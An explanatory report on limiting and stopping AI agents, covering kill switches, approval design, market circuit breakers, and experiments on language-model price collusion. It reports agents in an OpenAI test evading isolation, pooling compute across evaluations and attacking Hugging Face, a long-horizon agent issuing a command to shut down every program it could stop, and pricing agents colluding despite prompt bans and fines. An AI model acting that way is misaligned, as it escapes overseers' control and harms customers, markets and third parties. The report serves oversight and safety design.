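Stopping an agent is especially awkward when a payment is in progress. If the agent has sent a payment request but received no reply, its record does not show whether the money has moved. Restarting the task could pay the bill twice, so someone needs to check with the bank first.

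A sensible stop function therefore works in this order:

1. The enforcement point refuses all new actions by the agent and its sub-agents.
2. The operator's software cancels their passwords, payment tokens and mandates.
3. It cancels or freezes each pending action, according to rules that the operator set in advance.
4. Staff compare the action log with the records of banks, shops and exchanges, and decide what to finish or undo.

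Cancelling is not always the safer choice in the third step. Suppose an agent has bought shares and placed an order to sell them if the price falls. Cancelling that order exposes the owner to a larger loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that when an agent cannot complete a task, it should report what it has done, explain why it stopped and save its state so that it can resume. This is useful, but after a runaway session, staff should trust the enforcement point's log more than the agent's account.

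Some effects remain even after a careful clean-up. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied, and that restoring a file does not withdraw a published release.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company stopped and later restarted an agent that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the agent took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the combined result.

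OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also gave users a better view of the model's actions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

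To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before running. The low rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the command could have done.

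OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks. It made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But it does not publish the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The account shows that a company can deploy such a monitor, but gives outsiders little evidence of how well it works.

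### How people supervise agents

Users make the final decision in OpenAI's system, so their behaviour matters. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this view. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, which is the closest category to runaway behaviour. So people sometimes interrupt an agent because it is doing too much, but more often to help it with the task. The study does not measure how many harmful actions people failed to notice.

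Human supervision also decreases as tasks get more complex. Among Anthropic's business customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Claude Code partly compensates by requesting clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but an agent stuck in a loop may not detect the problem.

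The study's estimate that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible has a similar limitation. Anthropic could not link its business customers' calls into sessions, so it judged each call separately. A series of small, reversible actions that together caused lasting harm would not count as irreversible.

### Fewer approvals in better places

The main argument for asking less often is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. This could reflect fatigue, but it could also mean that most requests were harmless. Even if users approve most requests without much thought, the 7% they don't approve may include serious mistakes.

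Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step an agent takes, the work of checking moves into the software that sets permissions, keeps records and interrupts the agent. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox", because the agent becomes more useful as people watch less, while accountability depends more on systems that the public can rarely inspect.

They examined 63 public sources about agents, including 46 research papers, to see which controls each one clearly described:

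| Control | Sources that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Records of the agent's actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |

Another 40 sources mentioned checkpoints but did not fully explain them. The figures suggest that a detailed log is much easier to find than an explanation of who can stop the agent in time. They do not show how many agents lack these controls, because one person did most of the classification, the sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not describe in public.

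Shi and DiFranzo propose requiring approval before an agent takes an action that is serious or hard to reverse, that it is very uncertain about, or that affects someone other than the user. The request should show the action's exact effect. Before paying for a flight, for example, the agent should show the itinerary, the final price, the travellers and the restrictions, because "Shall I proceed?" gives the user too little information to judge.

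Anthropic gives an example of an action that warrants such a stop. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program's code), and the agent prepared to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is designed to block this action because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible.

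The case against fewer approvals is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to need one. If the software classifies a serious action as minor, nobody sees it before it happens. A sequence of minor actions can also cause harm without requiring approval, as with the hospital discharges. The companies that recommend fewer approvals often sell agents, which are more attractive to customers when they interrupt less.

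Requiring human approval for every action doesn't solve these problems either, because a tired reviewer may miss both the misclassified action and the harmful sequence. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, it is better to combine prior approval with a monitor that judges the whole sequence and a ceiling that applies if both fail. Operators can estimate how many mistakes they are missing by checking a random sample of the actions that went ahead without approval, much as Dayos does with its password resets.

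## Order limits and trading halts in financial markets

Stock markets dealt with automated traders long before AI agents existed, and their rules combine ceilings, monitors and stop functions. The broker checks each order before passing it on, the exchange keeps the price within a band, and all the exchanges stop trading together if the market falls severely. These controls depend on the order and the market rather than the trader's reasons, so they apply equally to a person, a conventional trading program and an AI agent.

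### Checks at the broker

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls designed to reject an order if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
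- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period; or
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot raise their own thresholds. It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial ones. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

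The rule sets no threshold amounts. Mondaq reports that SEC staff, in answers published in 2014, left them to each broker's "reasonable business judgment". A broker could therefore set a threshold so high that it rarely stops an order.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router, the program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years:

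1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.
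5. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it did not own those shares and would have to buy them back. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

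Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and updated late when trading was heavy.

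That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The final loss was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. At the same rate, $2 million in positions would have cost Knight around $140,000. This estimate is rough because the account also held positions from other sources and a working limit might have stopped some legitimate trading.

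Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but those servers then started Power Peg as well. The company had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

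Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the router, which created the errors. An enforcement point has to be the last thing an order passes through, or a later component can undo its work. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5 and wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

### The European rules

The EU has more detailed rules for investment firms' trading algorithms in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6.

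| Control | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Limits before deployment | Set limits on the number of securities and trading venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the size of positions |
| Price collar | Block or cancel orders outside a set price range |
| Order limits | Block orders of unusually large value or volume |
| Message limit | Prevent an excessive number of messages that submit, change or cancel orders |
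| Execution throttle | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Real-time alerts | Generate an alert within five seconds of the event |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues immediately |

Two parts of RTS 6 would have helped Knight. The first, the execution throttle, is meant to stop a program that keeps repeating itself. The second requires firms to count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it, which is the same idea as reserving money before an agent acts. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders.

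The kill functionality would have helped less. It cancels orders that have not yet executed, but Knight's problem was mostly the trades it had already made. A firm can use it selectively only if it knows which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order.

The five-second deadline applies only to the alert. Staff then have to act "as soon as possible". Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made over 7,000 in five seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

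A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must run their orders through its own checks, separate from any the clients have. RTS 6 also lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

EU rules for trading venues, reproduced by Better Regulation, require exchanges to cap the number of orders each member sends per second and to have mechanisms to manage volatility. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders themselves, so stopping them doesn't depend entirely on the firm whose system has failed.

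### Price bands for single stocks

US exchanges use "limit up-limit down" bands, which prevent a stock from trading too far from its recent price. The SEC approved them as a pilot in May 2012 and made them permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan gives the formula. If *R* is the reference price and *p* the permitted percentage, then

price band = *R* ± (*R* × *p*)

The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one.

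For stocks priced above $3, *p* is 5% for those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for stocks in either index and for other stocks priced at $3 or less.

If the best offer to sell falls to the lower price band, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds before any pause. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band in that time, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it may extend the pause by another five.

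### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, lists three levels:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

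A halt stops trading in all US shares and stock options, including those of companies outside the index, according to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about*. Each level can halt trading only once a day, so after a 7% halt, the next one comes at 13%, even if the index recovers and falls by 7% again.

### One order through every check

Suppose an agent misreads a news story and tries to buy 10,000 shares of a large company at up to $27 each, while the stock trades at $25. Its owner has a $1 million threshold at the broker and has already used $600,000. The broker's settings are invented, but the price band and the market-wide threshold follow the real rules.

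| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's maximum order value, $300,000 | 10,000 × $27 = $270,000 | Passes |
| Broker's price collar, 10% | $27 is below $27.50 | Passes |
| Customer's threshold, $1 million | $600,000 + $270,000 = $870,000 | Passes |
| Exchange's price band, 5% | $25 × 1.05 = $26.25 | No trades above $26.25 |
| Market-wide halt, 7% | The S&P 500 is down 2% | No halt |

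The agent buys 6,000 shares at prices between $25 and $26.25, and then no one is willing to sell at $26.25 or less. Depending on the exchange's rules, the order for the remaining 4,000 shares may stay as a bid at $26.25. If nobody fills or cancels the bid within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The owner can use the pause to cancel the bid.

The band has limited the overpayment to $1.25 a share, or at most $7,500, but every check has let the mistaken purchase through because neither the order nor its size was unusual. The checks would work better if the agent got stuck in a loop and repeated the order. A second identical order would bring the total to $1.14 million, so the broker would reject it even if it didn't notice the duplicate.

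The band also moves with the five-minute average price. If other buyers follow the agent, both rise, so the band slows a price change more than it prevents one. The market-wide halt would not respond to a stock becoming too expensive, because only a fall in the index triggers it.

### Whether halts calm a market

Halts are meant to give people time to find mistakes, read the news and decide whether to buy at the lower price. The main objection is that halts may speed up the fall they are supposed to stop. As the market approaches the threshold for a halt, investors who fear being unable to sell later may sell now, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theoretical model of it in 1994.

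The best-known example is the circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It crossed both again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the following day, and its spokesman cited a magnet effect.

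Defenders of halts reply that China's thresholds were badly chosen. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so investors had a good reason to sell quickly. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

The US halts were triggered four times in March 2020. The first came on 9 March, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% less than five minutes after the opening (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*, Fortune). The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though exchanges, which run the halts, took part in the review.

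This evidence is inconclusive because halts happen only on extraordinary days, and nobody can observe the same day without one. China's investors might have sold just as fast with no circuit breaker, and the US market might have recovered by itself. There are more data on single stocks, for which SEC staff documented many limit states and pauses. But frequent pauses do not show that the price changes they interrupted were mistakes.

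Keeping the thresholds secret might weaken the magnet effect, since investors cannot rush to trade before a limit they do not know. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as copied by the British regulator, the FCA, European venues must publish their policies for managing volatility but may keep the exact settings secret. However, secrecy also prevents honest traders from planning for a halt.

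### When the trader is a language-model agent

Ordinary investors can already let AI agents trade for them. The US broker Robinhood announced such a product on 27 May 2026. Customers connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to an account separate from their other investments. The agent can use only the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The first version could trade only shares.

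The separate account is a resource ceiling and probably the product's most useful protection. The others depend on the customer. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers get a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. They can also review trades beforehand, but LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that they can turn this review off and that the agent's decisions count as theirs either way. Robinhood warns in *Put institutional power to work* that agents' strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

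A single agent of this kind is unlikely to repeat Knight's failure. A language model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so it could not place 1,500 orders a second unless it wrote a separate program for that. Its mistakes are more likely to resemble the purchase in the example, a plausible order based on a false belief, which limits on price and size are not designed to catch.

AI agents also make testing before deployment harder. Under RTS 6, a designated person must authorise each algorithm and every substantial update, and the firm remains responsible for software it buys from others. An agent's strategy can change whenever its user rewrites the prompt or the supplier replaces the model. An investment firm could treat each change as an update and retest the agent, but private customers have no such duty because they are not investment firms.

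The larger concern is that many agents may make the same mistake at once. Suppose 5,000 people each own $20,000 of the same stock and use agents built on the same model. If a false report leads the agents to sell all their shares, $100 million of stock reaches the market together. Each order is small, comes from a different customer and is for shares the customer owns, so brokers have little reason to reject any of them. The price bands and market-wide halts would be the first controls to react, and only after the price had moved.

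Some experimental evidence supports this concern. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models consistently followed the strategies in their prompts, and price bubbles formed. He points out that prompts can lead agents to behave alike in ways that affect the market's stability. But the simulation included only these agents, so it cannot show how much they would move a real market, where other investors might buy what the agents were selling.

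### Regulators' positions

US regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. In January 2026 FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, published Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which lists "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. Ruppert warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or pursue badly designed goals that harm investors or markets. The post creates no new requirements, and FINRA describes its rules as technology-neutral. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI".

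This position works well for checks on single orders, since a $270,000 order carries the same financial risk whoever places it. It is less convincing for the problem of many similar agents, because each broker sees only its own customers.

In a speech on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She said existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents and that firms could not realistically have a person involved in every action. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes this as a possible change of approach after years in which the Bank considered existing rules sufficient.

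She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

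A kill switch for AI trading agents would be harder to build than a halt based on prices. If it stopped only agents, exchanges would have to know which orders came from them. RTS 6 requires firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, but not the language model behind the algorithm, so two firms might not know that they depended on the same model. Stopping the agents would also remove those that were buying, which could make a fall in prices worse. If the switch stopped everyone, it would differ from existing halts mainly in what triggered it.

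In the autumn, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later in November, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the committee had examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

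In January 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of financial firms in Britain, of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to potential serious harm. Computer Weekly reports that the two agreed in April to take steps in response.

International bodies have not yet set detailed limits for trading agents. IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in March 2025 that covered algorithmic trading and the industry's dependence on outside suppliers but proposed no order limits. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, called in June 2026 for tighter safeguards against the risks from AI agents.

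### Where the controls are missing

On US stock exchanges, price bands and market-wide halts apply only during regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. An agent can keep trading in the evening, when fewer people trade and an order of the same size may move the price further. The broker's checks still apply then, so the agent's owner could ask the broker to refuse its orders outside regular hours.

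Decentralised exchanges, which trade cryptocurrencies through software on a blockchain, can lack all three layers of protection. Anyone with a digital wallet can trade on them directly, so there may be no broker to check the order. They have no common trading halt, as US stock exchanges do. Completed trades are generally final, whereas a stock exchange can sometimes cancel a trade made in obvious error.

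Many of these exchanges let the trader set a slippage limit, the worst price they will accept, and the trade fails if the price is worse. This works like a price collar, except that the trader chooses it. A mistaken agent that sets its own slippage limit can set it too loosely.

Agents already trade on such venues with real money. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange. When the contest ended in early November, four of the six had lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than half its stake. One contest lasting a few weeks is weak evidence of which model trades best.

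When an agent trades without a broker, its owner has to supply the checks a broker would have made. The simplest is to give the agent its own wallet holding only as much money as the owner can afford to lose. Some wallets can also enforce spending limits or a list of permitted exchanges in their own code. These measures protect the owner's money, but they don't protect other traders if many agents sell at once.

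## Limits on agents that coordinate with one another

Many agents selling the same stock at once can move its price even if each one stays within its own limits. Limits on single agents leave similar gaps wherever agents act as a group, whether they cooperate on purpose or only react to one another:

- **Pooled permissions:** a delivery company's agent may confirm a customer's address, and an airline's agent may confirm her holiday dates. Anyone who asks both learns when her house will be empty.
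- **Multiplied budgets:** a ticket shop sells each buyer at most four tickets, but a reseller with 500 agents can buy 2,000.
- **Aligned prices:** the agents of two competing shops both stop cutting prices, although they have never exchanged a message.

Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations could catch pooled permissions only within one chain of delegation. The delivery company and the airline keep separate records, so neither can see the combination. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research on disclosures that are harmless separately but reveal something prohibited together, and concludes that controls must account for what other agents have already disclosed.

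### Pricing programs before language models

Most of the experimental evidence on coordination without contact concerns prices. Economists compare sellers' prices with a competitive level, known as the Nash equilibrium, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. If all sellers charge more than this, they can earn higher profits at their customers' expense.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which programs repeatedly set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries actions and keeps an estimate of how well each one works in each situation. They could see the sellers' past prices but could not send messages.

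The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. This also happened when the researchers varied the sellers' costs, the demand and the number of sellers.

Critics doubted that real shops would use such programs, because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit a program trained this way.

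### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices immediately, so they avoid the training problem. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its prompt included its costs, but not how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. The prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

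Each unit cost 1 to make. If the sellers charged *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

units sold by seller 1 = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. The formula shows why a seller might avoid cutting its price:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit per round | Seller 2's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
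| Both charge what a monopolist would, 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Seller 1 cuts its price to 1.65, seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

The price cut earns seller 1 about 7 more in the first round. If seller 2 responds by charging the competitive price and seller 1 follows, seller 1 then earns about 11 less in every round of the price war.

In the original experiments, which used GPT-4, prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, neither of which would look suspicious to a regulator. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist's. The prompt that mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor led to an average price of 1.69.

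In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using only the prompt that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, both about 22% above the competitive level.

The agents' efforts to avoid price wars explain part of this. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. But the agents retaliated only weakly, so they seem to have been guarding against a much harsher price war than they ever started. Even under the prompt that led to higher prices, if one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next round.

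It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived random changes in demand and differences in product quality, but they acknowledge that their market was simple and that they tested only one length of time. Most of their experiments had two sellers, whereas a real shop may face dozens of competitors, including new ones attracted by the high prices. Owners also have a reason to make their agents more aggressive. When the researchers paired the two prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than the other, although both still charged more than the competitive price.

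On the other hand, real agents may have more ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded by communicating directly. Some companies, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI for pricing. Adams and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could a better understanding of what each customer will pay.

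### Trading without seeing each other's orders

Sellers in these experiments could see each other's prices. Coordination should be harder in a financial market, where traders see the price of a share but usually not who placed which order. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who know something about an asset's value that other investors do not. If they trade heavily, the price soon reflects what they know and their advantage disappears. They earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

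In slides with the same title, Yang (2025) describes the set-up as a repeated version of Kyle's standard 1985 trading model, with Q-learning programs as the speculators. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". One way they did so was to trade cautiously until they inferred from the price that someone else was trading heavily, and then trade heavily themselves. Other investors lose from this caution because prices become less informative.

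In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement and to imply wrongdoing. His point about the word is fair and matters in court, but it does not help investors who trade at worse prices. A more serious problem is that the result comes from a model and simulations. A real trading firm would have to train such programs in a changing market, and competitors could exploit them during training.

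### Telling agents not to collude

A shop owner worried about collusion might ask the agent whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, its answer was no. An owner could also forbid collusion in the prompt.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether such a ban works. They used a market from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its competitor's costs are the reverse. In every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and the price of a product depends on the total:

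price = 100 − (total output ÷ 2)

The agents ran firms that competed on quantity, which economists call Cournot competition. They saw the prices, quantities, profits and market shares of the last 30 rounds but could not message each other. They could collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product.

The experiment compared three conditions:

- **No rules:** each agent tried to maximise its firm's profit.
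- **Rules in the prompt:** a fixed text prohibited collusion and market division, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it.
- **Enforced rules:** software outside the agents watched the market and punished firms that appeared to be dividing it.

The enforced rules were a "governance graph", a public file listing every status a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. A firm starts as active. If evidence of collusion continues, the firm receives a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension, during which it may not produce anything. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm can return to good standing by competing normally for long enough. The software that detects collusion uses fixed thresholds and no language model.

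The researchers wanted the punishment to outweigh the gain. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, then collusion does not pay if

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

For example, if dividing the market earns a firm an extra $100 and the firm has a 50% chance of being sanctioned, the sanction has to cost it at least $200 to cancel the expected gain.

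The researchers measured how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the competitive level and gave each run a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six line-ups of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Enforced rules |
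|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prompt condition tested a written ban, which is the easiest precaution and probably the first a company would try. The ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied between models. When two Grok agents competed, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini agents it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six line-ups.

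The prompt condition also helps to rule out the possibility that enforcement worked only by telling the agents that collusion was forbidden. It does not fully isolate the effect of the fines, because agents under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover. A fourth condition, with these notices but no fines, would have shown how much the fines contributed.

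The threat of punishment alone did not stop the agents from breaking the rules. Over 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted at least once in 81 of them.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on market shares, not on what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues reported that firms often settled on making about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. Given the firms' costs, this would count as severe collusion. But buyers would be better off, at least while this lasted, because total output of each product would be 85 units at a price of 57.50, compared with about 73 units at 63.33 under normal competition.

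The software that punished the firms relied on much the same quantities as the final score, so agents that learned to stay just below its thresholds would have scored well even if they were still coordinating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could exploit fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market leaves out a lot. Their experiment is good evidence that a ban in a prompt is unreliable, but weaker evidence that these particular sanctions would protect customers.

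### A group of 1,200 agents

Agents can coordinate in much larger groups than the pairs used in some experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

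These figures are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which were missing a small part of the activity. Even so, they show why people cannot supervise a group this large by reading its messages. At one minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages.

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents pooled work and computing power from separate evaluations and achieved more than any one of them might have alone. A ceiling on each evaluation would therefore not have limited what the group could put into a single project. OpenAI also says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it still sells systems in which agents work together.

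### Limits for the whole group

The most direct remedy for multiplied budgets is a single limit shared by all of an owner's agents. This extends the conservation rule for delegated budgets to agents that the owner started separately. The ticket shop would count the reseller's 500 agents as one buyer and sell them four tickets in total, but the reseller has a strong incentive to hide that it owns them all.

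A shared limit is little trouble for honest owners if they can decide how to divide it among their agents. It becomes a nuisance when it suits individuals better than organisations. A school that needs 30 tickets for a class trip looks like a reseller to the shop's software, so the shop needs a way to grant exceptions.

An operator can also cap the number of agents that run at once. This limits the group's computing power and makes it easier to supervise. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, whereas 1,200 can form 719,400. However, the work takes longer with fewer agents. If an agent needs one minute to check a document, 100 agents can check 1,200 documents in 12 minutes, but ten agents need two hours. A cap also achieves little if each remaining agent can do more, so it works best with a shared budget.

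A controlled channel is the only route through which agents can contact each other. The operator records it and can restrict the kinds of message it carries. For example, the operator could let two shops' agents arrange to share a delivery van but not discuss next week's prices. Such restrictions are easier to enforce with fixed message formats than with free text, but fixed formats prevent agents from raising a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a blocked road.

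Such channels are harder to organise between companies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that legal and privacy constraints can prevent companies from putting all their records in one place, and that the companies may have no common authority they trust to do so. Controlled channels also don't stop prices from aligning without messages. The sellers and traders in the experiments had no private channel because they got the information they needed from the market itself.

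Hiding competitors' prices would make this kind of alignment harder. But customers need to see those prices to compare shops, and a shop could collect them by posing as a customer.

All these limits face what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the "boundary problem", the difficulty of telling where useful cooperation ends and harmful collusion begins. In the Cournot market, for example, firms that each concentrate on the product they make more cheaply may be dividing the market or just being efficient, and a strict monitor would punish them in either case.

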